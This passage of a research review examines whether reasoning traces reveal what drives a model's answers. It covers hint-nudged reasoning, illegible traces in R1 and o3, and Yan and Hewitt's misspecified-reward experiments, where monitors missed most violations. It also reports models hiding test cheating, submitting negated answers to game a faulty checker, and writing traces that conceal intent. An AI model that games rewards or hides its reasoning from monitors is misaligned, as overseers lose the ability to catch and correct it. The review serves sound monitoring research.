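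A longer trace has more room to mention an influence, and Guan and colleagues found that reasoning length is an important factor in monitorability when a model is in use. But when Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit during the distilled model's training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although its performance improved slightly. They suggest that longer training responses encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning.

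Training for brevity can also reduce monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* used a length penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. A judge model rated how completely and legibly the traces presented the reasoning, from 0 to 4. The average rating on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 steps, and ratings also fell on two other benchmarks.

Rewarding length does not reliably restore the missing information. In the same paper, a smaller model had learned to hide its cheating on programming tests, and a monitor reading its traces caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Further training with a reward for every token in the trace raised this to 3.9%. Rewarding the trace for being informative about the output raised it to 37.4%, with traces of almost the same average length.

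### Why a trace may leave out a hint

Outcome-only training tends to preserve the kinds of sentence that help the model reach right answers. These sentences may compute an intermediate result, recall a fact that later steps need, or correct an earlier mistake. "The professor suggested B" usually does none of these, because the hint is already in the prompt, so the reward gives the model little reason to write the sentence or to hide it. Mentions of the hint will then appear mostly as a side effect of other habits, such as summarising the question or reconsidering a doubtful step. This explanation fits an early gain followed by a plateau, though neither Chen, Benton and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues tested it.

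The same argument applies when following the hint increases reward. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the wrong hints too, but its traces seldom mentioned them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) likewise found that traces did not consistently disclose reward-seeking shortcuts.

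A hint that the trace never mentions may still affect the answer through the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "nudged reasoning". At each step, the hint slightly shifts which fact the model recalls, how it phrases that fact and whether it reconsiders. Suppose a trace contains 21 independent remarks, each equally likely to favour or oppose option B, and the answer follows the majority. Without a hint, the answer is B half the time. If the hint raises each remark's chance of favouring B from 50% to 60%, the answer is B about 83% of the time, although no single remark looks unusual.

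Macar and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made the model choose the suggested answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the suggestion. They then removed the suggestion from the prompt and had the model continue the trace 100 times from its first sentence, 100 times from its first two sentences, and so on. The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

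The hint was no longer there, so the experiment shows that the text itself was biased. But Macar and colleagues had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, and such traces would tend to favour that answer even if they had arisen by chance. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B screened job applications. Changing only the candidate's name, and with it the implied gender and ethnicity, altered which considerations the model raised about an otherwise identical résumé. Those considerations affected whether it recommended an interview. Models almost never mention such a bias in their traces, but part of its effect here seems to have passed through the reasons the model wrote.

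### Telling nudged reasoning from later justification

A trace written after the model has settled on its answer could also lead the same model to that answer once the hint is gone. In a study by Cox and colleagues, models hardly needed a trace to spot anachronisms, but when the researchers substituted a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time. So changing the trace can change a model's answer even when the trace didn't produce the original answer.

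Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, they kept a trace written without the hint, added the hint to the question, and recorded how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. To measure the effect through the trace, they left the hint out of the question and substituted a trace that had been written with the hint present but did not mention it.

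When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the answer appeared in the question's metadata, while the effect through the trace was larger when black squares marked the answers. A trace's failure to mention the hint therefore does not prove that the whole trace was invented afterwards. But a trace that ends by naming the hinted answer can produce an effect through the trace even if its reasoning played no part in choosing that answer.

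Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was in metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with more samples for the professor's suggestion as a sign of incomplete reporting. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be about 90%, and a monitor that reads one trace would still miss most cases. Their automatic judge was also unreliable, with 36% precision and 31% recall.

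The two accounts make different predictions about tests that keep the hint in the prompt:

| Test | If the hint nudges the reasoning | If the trace justifies a settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer before it writes anything, then again after each sentence | The hinted answer becomes more likely gradually | The hinted answer is likely from the start |
| Replace the trace with one written without the hint | The answer tends to follow the new trace | The model tends to keep the hinted answer |
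| Correct a biased step and let the model continue | The answer often changes | The model finds another argument or ignores the correction |

The last row draws on Cox and colleagues' steering experiments. The models sometimes invented false premises, as in the Messi example, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Real traces may combine both processes, since a model can start with a weak preference and then strengthen it through its own biased remarks.

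Internal probes could show when the hinted answer first appears, but they may instead detect the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested a probe on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before a wrong candidate answer first appeared in the trace. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. In a different setting, with Qwen3-8B and another type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate.

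## Reasoning models whose traces became hard to read

Most of the traces described so far were readable, even when they left something out. Some larger reasoning models have also written traces that people struggle to follow, with mixed languages, familiar words used in odd senses, or strings of apparent nonsense. Answer-only rewards don't depend on the trace's wording, so they don't penalize such text when the answer is correct. That doesn't explain why the text appears, or why some developers' models produce much more of it than others.

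### Language mixing in R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without supervised examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and on the format of the response. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer but were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the multilingual pretraining data.

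The run had a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. If a trace was e¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the reference model than under the trained model, the penalty was about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a right answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured how far the wording had moved since the start of training.

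For R1, the successor model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The language reward is the fraction of words in a trace that are in the target language, so a 200-word trace with 20 Chinese words scores 0.9 if the target is English. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had also started from readable examples. The model's language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. Sullivan and Koller cite this kind of loss in performance as support for their theorem that a cap on drift also caps reward, but a slight loss on one of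 two benchmarks is weak evidence for a general trade-off. The reward is also a crude measure of legibility, since a random string of English words would score 1.

Traces that mix languages can still be legible, since bilingual people switch languages too. The mixing also seems to shift toward the languages the model handles best. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that traces reverted to the language that dominated pretraining as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small model distilled from R1 reasoned consistently in English and Chinese but not in languages such as Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. A likely reason is that models solve more problems in their strongest languages, so traces in them get more reward. This shift makes traces harder to read for a Telugu speaker but easier for an English speaker.

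### A test of fourteen models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared traces from 14 models. R1 answered 100 GPQA-Diamond questions three times each, without the answer options, which made the questions harder. GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (from Alibaba's Qwen team) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave coherent final responses. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to produce less legible traces than smaller ones with the same kind of training.

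The R1 result has not held up. R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, Jose's data | 4.3 | 20% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
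| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Much of the nonsense was therefore probably due to a fault in how Targon ran R1 rather than something R1 had learned. Jose replied that the re-run was convincing on this point and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but is not confident.

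A hosting fault could also make question difficulty appear to reduce legibility. Suppose every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning the text into nonsense. A 1,000-token trace then goes wrong about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token trace about 63% of the time. Harder questions usually lead to longer traces, so their traces would be less legible even if difficulty had no effect of its own.

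The grading is uncertain too. Jose has acknowledged feedback that the judge gave inflated scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes the limits of language models as judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Studies also define illegibility differently. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant to the task, so even a clear digression counts against the trace.

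### The vocabulary of o3

The evidence for o3 is stronger because OpenAI had access to checkpoints from the model's training run. In one trace, the model wrote "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary human text.

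Some less conspicuous words also changed meaning during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked several terms over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but they became more common and referred more often to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the scenario in the prompt. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. Such terms may be a bigger problem for monitoring than obvious nonsense, because a reader can take "aggregator" in its usual sense and not notice that the model is reasoning about its grader.

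The repetitive nonsense may have a different origin. Schoen later reported in an online discussion that loops of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" were much rarer before o3's safety training. If so, outcome-only training produced the new meanings, but later training caused most of the loops.

Newer models have changed in different directions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found non-Latin script in 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from early 2026, compared with 0.016% for the older GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so the increase resembles R1-Zero's language mixing more than o3's loops.

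### Four explanations

Odd wording could be a useful form of compression, in which one word replaces a phrase. "Watchers" is a plausible example, since it covers every possible observer. But a reward for correct answers doesn't favour short traces unless the developer adds a length penalty or the traces run into a length limit. R1-Zero had a generous limit, and its traces grew longer. Compression also wouldn't explain repeating "illusions" several times in a row, which makes a trace longer.

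The wording might drift because nothing constrains it. If a plain word and an odd one lead to the right answer equally often, chance can determine which one becomes common. Sullivan and Koller found that separate reinforcement learning runs developed different linguistic habits, even with the same starting model and data. This fits drift better than a search for one best shorthand, although several shorthands could be equally good.

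The odd words may also be leftovers, which 1a3orn calls "spandrels". GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so a useless word in a successful trace gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Suppose half of all traces include a re-check and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. A fifth of the re-checking traces also contain a repeated word that never appears in traces without a re-check. Traces with the word then succeed 70% of the time and traces without it only 59%, although the word contributes nothing.

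As training makes re-checking universal, the word spreads from a tenth of all traces to a fifth. After that, the reward doesn't make it more common on average, because re-checking traces succeed equally often with and without it. This process can make leftover tokens more common, but it can't explain o3's loops without another cause, such as lucky samples or weights shared with a useful habit. A report by Meta on a coding model, quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, fits this account. According to the report, gibberish usually lowered rewards and declined early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later when some garbled attempts succeeded.

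Finally, odd tokens might give the model extra computation regardless of their meaning. A Transformer does computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results. However, a token whose identity doesn't matter can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, so filler adds parallel computation but not the sequential steps that hard problems need. 1a3orn suggests a variant in which filler helps the model break out of a repetitive pattern by pushing the old text further back in its context. If so, odd words should appear in large blocks, and there should be fewer of them in models that can use tools, because a tool call also interrupts the pattern.

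Deliberate concealment is a fifth possibility, but 1a3orn considers it unlikely. o3 used "marinade" at 6,943 times its normal frequency in alignment tests, a slightly lower multiple than in the science questions, where there was less reason to hide anything.

These explanations predict different results when an experimenter edits only the odd words. 1a3orn discusses deleting the words, and the other two edits would further help distinguish the explanations.

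| Explanation | Delete the odd words | Replace them with filler of equal length | Translate them into plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the trace gets longer |
| Drift | Accuracy falls if the words carry content | Accuracy falls if the words carry content | Accuracy holds at a similar length |
| Leftover tokens | Little change | Little change | Little change |
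| Extra computation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds at a similar length |

In the removal experiment, Jose truncated the reasoning at a legibility threshold rather than making any of these three edits. Accuracy fell by 53% when the model was given only the text before the cut. Truncation also removes any readable steps after the cut and shortens the trace, so the drop suggests that the removed text as a whole was useful, but not that the garbled words were. A fairer comparison would also cut readable traces at the same lengths.

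Other results suggest that length matters. An experiment reported separately from *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, by the same researcher, gave QwQ complete traces and had it answer. QwQ answered correctly more often when the traces were more garbled, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length. Jose also drew 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible traces were either more or less likely to be correct.

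Before publishing the paper, Jose favoured a mixture of two explanations, in which leftover tokens become slightly useful because they give the model extra computation. Jose expected that deleting them would make performance slightly worse, and warned that the deletion could confuse a model used to seeing them. Jose and nostalgebraist agree that garbled reasoning could be better than stopping early and still be worse than readable reasoning. The 53% drop concerns only the comparison with stopping early.

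All of these explanations are compatible with an objective that does not depend on wording. Compression and extra computation would raise the success rate, which the objective rewards, while drift and leftovers only need to avoid lowering it. DeepSeek's language reward provides a partial test, because if the language mixing were pure drift, keeping the model to one language would not lower its scores. Mathematics scores did not change, which is consistent with drift. Coding scores fell slightly, which could mean that some of the mixing was useful or that the second reward interfered with the first.

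### Why some developers' traces stay readable

The supervised examples used before reinforcement learning may affect whether traces stay readable. Nostalgebraist argues that a model that starts with a readable style may keep it, and notes that models from many developers are far more readable than o3. In DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter experiment, language consistency declined despite the readable examples, so a readable start isn't always enough. It may be enough in other runs, particularly if the odd wording brings no advantage.

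Schoen puts more weight on direct training on traces. Developers rarely disclose everything they reward, so a readable trace may result from training pressure that outsiders can't see. Anthropic has said that it trained directly on traces in reinforcement learning until Claude 4.5, and that later models still began with supervised training on traces from earlier ones. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Anthropic also graded traces by accident while training Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. The readability of Claude's traces is therefore poor evidence about what outcome-only training does to traces.

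The same review reports that graders could see the traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. But a grader that sees a trace doesn't necessarily reward clear prose. It may reward whatever makes the answer look good, or ignore the trace. o3 received supervised safety training on its traces, which apparently made their language worse.

Training on final outputs could also carry over to the trace, because the same weights produce both. But this doesn't always happen, since o3 wrote ordinary English to users while its traces contained "vantage" and "marinade". To compare the three possible causes, a developer would have to train the same starting model several times, leaving out a different one each time. Without such experiments, explanations of the differences between companies remain conjecture.

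### Whether weaker models can follow

Legibility can be measured by how much a trace helps another model, as well as by a judge's rating. When Roytburg and colleagues had small models continue from partial traces, DeepSeek-R1's traces ranked third of 12 for helpfulness and QwQ's fourth, although Jose's judge had given both models poor legibility scores. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, which leaves out the hardest questions.

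Longer traces tended to help the weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh, while R1 and QwQ wrote several thousand tokens with a lot of repetition. This verbosity may help weaker models because they need steps that a strong model can skip. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, and controlling for length barely changed that correlation.

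The researchers then asked small models to judge whether traces contained correct solutions. When Phi-3-Mini judged competition mathematics, its precision, the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong, tended to be higher for models whose traces had helped weaker models more. The rank correlation between precision and this helpfulness was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural errors.

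For natural errors, the monitors' average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of wrong traces caught, was 0.85 for R1 but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. For inserted errors, the scores were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.83. A concise trace can thus be harder to check than a rambling one, even if it contains no strange words. On graduate-level science questions, the link between helpful traces and better monitoring disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the small monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.

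Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because outside users see only summaries of those models' traces. A clear summary reveals little about the original's wording, so outsiders can't readily tell whether the strongest closed models' traces are becoming harder to read.

### Readable text that doesn't explain the answer

A model's answer can depend on a garbled trace or be unrelated to a fluent one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) approximated both cases by supervised training of small models, about the size of GPT-2, on synthetic word problems. One group of models learned from traces swapped between unrelated problems and never wrote a valid trace, yet correctly answered 82% of problems similar to their training data. Another group learned from traces in which 10% of the tokens in certain sentences were in random order. None of their traces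 passed verification either, but they were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean traces.

Even the models trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. The paper cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and its experiments did not measure faithfulness. They show that correct answers can come with irrelevant or disordered text even when the model has no incentive to conceal anything.

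Restoring plain English would therefore make a trace easier to read without revealing which parts the model used. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the importance of individual reasoning steps and tested whether it could be recovered from the text alone. It could be recovered reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones.

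## When the reward differs from the instructions

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt asked for a correct answer, and a correct answer earned the reward. Actual rewards often match the instructions less exactly. A programming task may come with tests that miss some bugs, and human raters may prefer long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Researchers call such a reward misspecified, and training on it can teach a model to do something other than what the prompt asks. Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether a reader of the traces would notice this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

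### Two rewards for the same prompts

For each task, Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of one starting model on the same prompts. They rewarded one copy, the control, for doing what the prompt asked and the other for a different behaviour. Both rewards depended only on the output, and the training objective had no KL penalty.

In the first task, the prompt makes an ordinary request and includes a word limit. The control earns a reward of 1 for staying within the limit, and the other copy earns 1 for exceeding it. Yan and Hewitt chose a limit for each model, between 909 and 1,472 words, so that about a tenth of the starting model's responses to a separate set of prompts would exceed it. Violations were therefore uncommon at first, but frequent enough for training to reinforce them.

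In the second task, the model judges two responses to a user's question, one labeled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. It divides one point between them by preference, and the prompt includes an instruction to judge fairly. Human raters had liked the two responses equally, so the control gets the highest reward for an even split. The other copy gets the highest reward for giving Gemini 0.9, and a score for Gemini above 0.7 counts as a violation.

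The third task uses programming problems with ten tests each. The prompt asks for a solution that passes all the tests, and the control copy earns a reward only if its code does so. The other copy earns a reward only if its code passes at least one test and fails at least one. This reward is harsher than most real flaws in tests, which may give full marks to some wrong solutions but normally give them to correct ones too. The violation rates are therefore not estimates of how often ordinary flaws lead to cheating.

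The starting models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. Yan and Hewitt ran every combination three times. A monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, then read each prompt and trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else.

### What the monitor missed

The main measure is the g-mean² score. The choice of reward replaces the hint, and the correction now accounts for violations that the control also makes. For example, GPT-OSS-20B wrote partly failing code 67% of the time after training on the misspecified reward, while the control did so 15% of the time, presumably through ordinary mistakes. The misspecified reward accounts for the 52-point difference, which is 78% of the violations, so a monitor that flags 78% of the violations gets the full detection score.

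On the other two tasks, the controls never broke the rule, so the correction changes nothing. Fu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are also equal in that case, which removes the uncertainty about which violations the monitor caught.

| Task (average of three models) | Violations by controls | Violations after misspecified reward | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
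| Judging two responses | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |
| All tasks | 5% | 87% | 0.13 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, the models wrote up to three times as many words as the prompt allowed, even though their traces were mainly about staying within it. These traces were short, averaging 120 to 160 words.

Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on. This second score, which averaged 0.17, counts every flag on the misspecified copy as correct, even if that output obeyed the prompt. For Nemotron on the word-limit task, the two scores were far apart, at 0.08 and 0.31, even though the model exceeded the limit almost every time. The difference must come from the few responses, if any, that stayed within the limit, so the lower score understates the monitor's performance.

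The judging task was the hardest to monitor, even though the traces often ended with the biased score. A strong preference for Gemini can be fair on a single pair, so the bias becomes obvious only over many pairs. A monitor that reads one trace at a time has little evidence of bias unless the trace mentions the model names as a reason, which these traces rarely did. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, improved monitoring on the other two tasks but not on this one.

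In programming, the result depended on how much the model wrote. Some traces contained a draft of the solution, and the monitor could find the bug in it. In other runs, the traces of both GPT-OSS models shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The 20-billion-parameter model's score of 0.27 had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Finding a bug in a draft is also little evidence of disclosure, because the monitor is checking the work rather than reading a stated intention.

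The explicit conflict between prompt and reward made little difference to average monitorability. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained on the same misspecified reward, the average went from 0.21 to 0.19. Monitorability fell for two models and rose for GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces listed more topics to cover. The monitor took the long lists as a sign of a long response.

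### Why the trace need not change

Like the gradient of the log-likelihood, the policy gradient has one term that changes which traces the model writes and another that changes what it writes after them. Exceeding a word limit takes no calculation, so the second term can train the model to do so even if the trace contributes nothing.

Suppose 99% of traces discuss how to stay within the limit and 1% state a plan to exceed it. At first, the output is too long 5% of the time after a compliant trace and 80% of the time after a trace that states the plan. If each kind of trace and output has its own adjustable score, as in the softmax table near the start, the log-odds of an overlong output after a compliant trace rise about six times as fast as the log-odds of a trace that states the plan. By the time overlong outputs are equally common after both kinds of trace, at roughly 80%, the reward no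 longer favours traces that state the plan, and their share has grown only from 1% to about 1.2%.

The result depends on the starting rates. If compliant traces had led to an overlong output only once in a thousand attempts, the log-odds of the candid trace would have risen eight times as fast as those of the overlong output, and most traces would have become candid. A model can learn a violation without mentioning it in the trace if it already commits that violation by accident fairly often. If the violation almost never happens without a plan, training has to make the plan more common.

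Removing the question from the context, as in Markovian training, would not necessarily prevent this. The same behaviour earns the reward on every prompt, so the model can store it in its weights and produce it regardless of the question or the trace. The completeness test of Jia, Benton and Easley would also miss this behaviour, because the test checks for information that passes from the question to the answer outside the trace.

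Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to leave their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. In one case, the trace reached 115,200 book arrangements, and the model submitted -115,200. The traces gave a monitor almost no evidence of cheating. In a programming version, the checker accepted any code that contained the word "else", and the smallest model stopped writing a trace.

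Wang and colleagues detected the minus signs by cutting the traces short and making the models answer immediately. The answers were already negative at early cut-off points, so they earned the faulty reward long before the reasoning was complete. The method depends on the exploit being easier than the task. It would be less useful if the task were to keep to a word limit, since that also takes little reasoning.

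Yan and Hewitt's follow-up shows that the output step is only part of the explanation. They gave traces from the misspecified copies to the untrained starting models, which then wrote the outputs. If the traces had not changed, the starting models should have broken the rules about as rarely as before.

| Task | Violations by the trained models | Violations by starting models given their traces |
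|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 85% to 93% |
| Judging two responses | 93% to 100% | 75% to 93% |
| Programming | 59% to 67% | 26% to 36% |

On the word-limit task, the traces alone were usually enough to produce overlong outputs. They listed more topics than a response could cover within the limit, but contained no mention of exceeding it. Training had therefore changed the traces as well, through the first term of the gradient or through the shared weights. Like the nudged reasoning in Macar and colleagues' work, the traces led to the result but did not include the influence behind it. The figures for the judging task are less informative, because the starting model could copy the score at the end of the trace.

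The programming results are the best evidence for a habit in the output step. The same traces led to about half as many violations when the starting model, rather than the trained model, wrote the code, and some of those violations would have been accidental bugs. Yan and Hewitt do not report the corresponding figures for traces from the control models, which would show how many were accidental.

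### Putting the reward into the prompt

Since the models mostly discussed what was in their prompts, Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the reward there too. Their method, reward-description training, assumes that the developer does not know what is wrong with the reward. The developer first does a normal training run, saving outputs and their rewards every ten steps for 50 separate prompts. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then reads outputs for the five prompts whose rewards varied most and writes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most increases the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.

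For the judging task, one description was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." Training then starts again from the original model. Half of the attempts at each prompt include the description, but the update treats every response as if the model had written it from the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to mention the reward when no description is present. Yan and Hewitt left the description out of the other half because, when every attempt had it, nearly all traces mentioned the reward, including those that scored badly. There were then almost no traces without a mention to compare them with.

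After this training, traces on the programming task included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and the two scores rose by 24 and 42 points.

| Task | Main score, before → after | Score for identifying the reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging two responses | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
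| Programming | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

In programming, the two scores differ mostly because code that fails all ten tests does not count as a violation. The monitor therefore loses points on the main score when it correctly detects that the model intends to write faulty code, but the code fails every test. On the word-limit task, GPT-OSS-120B's violation rate fell from 100% to 45%, and its main score also fell slightly.

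The method also caused false alarms about the controls, particularly in the judging task, where the control's reward was highest for an even split on every pair. The inferred description mentioned a tie "regardless of response quality". A control that repeats this describes its training accurately but sounds like a biased judge. The false alarms are understandable, since always declaring a tie is fair only because Yan and Hewitt had selected pairs that humans liked equally.

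Some descriptions were wrong. For two of the programming controls, the description said that solutions resembling a standard implementation would score better than other valid ones, but the real reward depended only on whether the code passed ten tests. The selection step selects descriptions that raise the reward, regardless of whether they are true, so this training can teach a model to give a false account of its own incentives.

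Reward-description training has the same structure as the answer-aware samplers described earlier. The model writes a trace with extra information in view, then learns to write similar text without it. The trace may therefore mention the reward without that statement affecting the output. In programming, there is some evidence that the statement does affect it. Starting models given the new traces wrote partly failing code 58% of the time, up from 30% with the old traces and close to the trained models' own 60%, so the new traces can produce the behaviour in another model. The trained model may still have also learned to write such code whether or not its trace mentions the reward. Deleting the statement from its trace would test this directly.

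A model trained this way still does what the faulty reward favours. Violations average 79%, compared with 87% before. If the description reveals the fault, it may be better for the developer to fix the reward and train again. The method is more useful when the reward is hard to fix, for example when it reflects human preferences.

Biddulph and Carroll left the model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward, so that the learned strategy would be written in words. In one of their three tasks, agreeing with delusional ideas earned more reward, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. Instructions that produced frequent violations usually described the exploit, and did so more consistently than the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending instructions reduced the violations and improved performance on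 the intended task. In most of these runs, Biddulph and Carroll had explicitly asked the second model to look for exploits, but a smaller test without that request gave results in the same direction. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so the instructions did not capture everything a model could learn through training.

### When output training changes the trace

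Yan and Hewitt's traces often kept discussing the prompt while the outputs changed. Output training can also make a trace look better behaved than the model is. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) found that this can happen even when the grader never sees the trace, and identified two causes.

Training a model to make its outputs look safe may also make its traces look safe, in two ways. The same weights write both texts, so the model may generalise from outputs to traces. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

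The second cause needs only a small difference in success rates. Suppose half of a model's traces mention a plan to cheat, and the output mentions the plan 30% of the time after such a trace and 5% of the time after any other. If a grader sees only the outputs and rejects every one that mentions the plan, the success rates are 70% and 95%. Each posterior update divides the odds that a trace mentions the plan by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After ten updates, fewer than 5% of traces mention the plan, but the model may cheat as often as before.

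The paper also introduces a countermeasure for each cause, and reports that together they improve both monitorability and task performance over regular training. Supervising the trace itself is a more direct danger. OpenAI reports that when this supervision is strong, models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave.

It is unclear how much of this happens in large training runs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a similar indirect pressure, in which a model can earn high rewards more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that sometimes end badly. Monitorability did not decline materially over two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI notes that two runs cannot rule out a decline at much larger scale. Many of the paper's tests also put the influence in the prompt, and a model is more likely to mention an influence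 found there than a preference stored in its weights.

### Exploits that need a plan

Models often state openly that they are going to cheat. OpenAI found that frontier reasoning models planning to subvert a task commonly wrote things like "Let's hack" in their traces. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, also found that agents explicitly justified the exploit in many traces.

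The difference probably depends on how much planning the exploit requires. An agent that wants to tamper with a test has to find the relevant file, work out what the test checks and edit it in the right order. A model rarely does this by accident, so it has to plan in the trace, as in the version of the toy example where violations almost never happened without a plan. Writing too many words or adding a minus sign requires no such plan. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose simple exploits like these, and they expect traces to be more informative about complex ones.

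A model may also learn something more general than a single exploit, namely to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this without relying on traces. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about a choice between two programming styles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards the first style and the developer prefers the second, and in the other copy's the preferences are reversed. The measure is

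grader gap = (rate of the first style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the first style when the developer prefers it)

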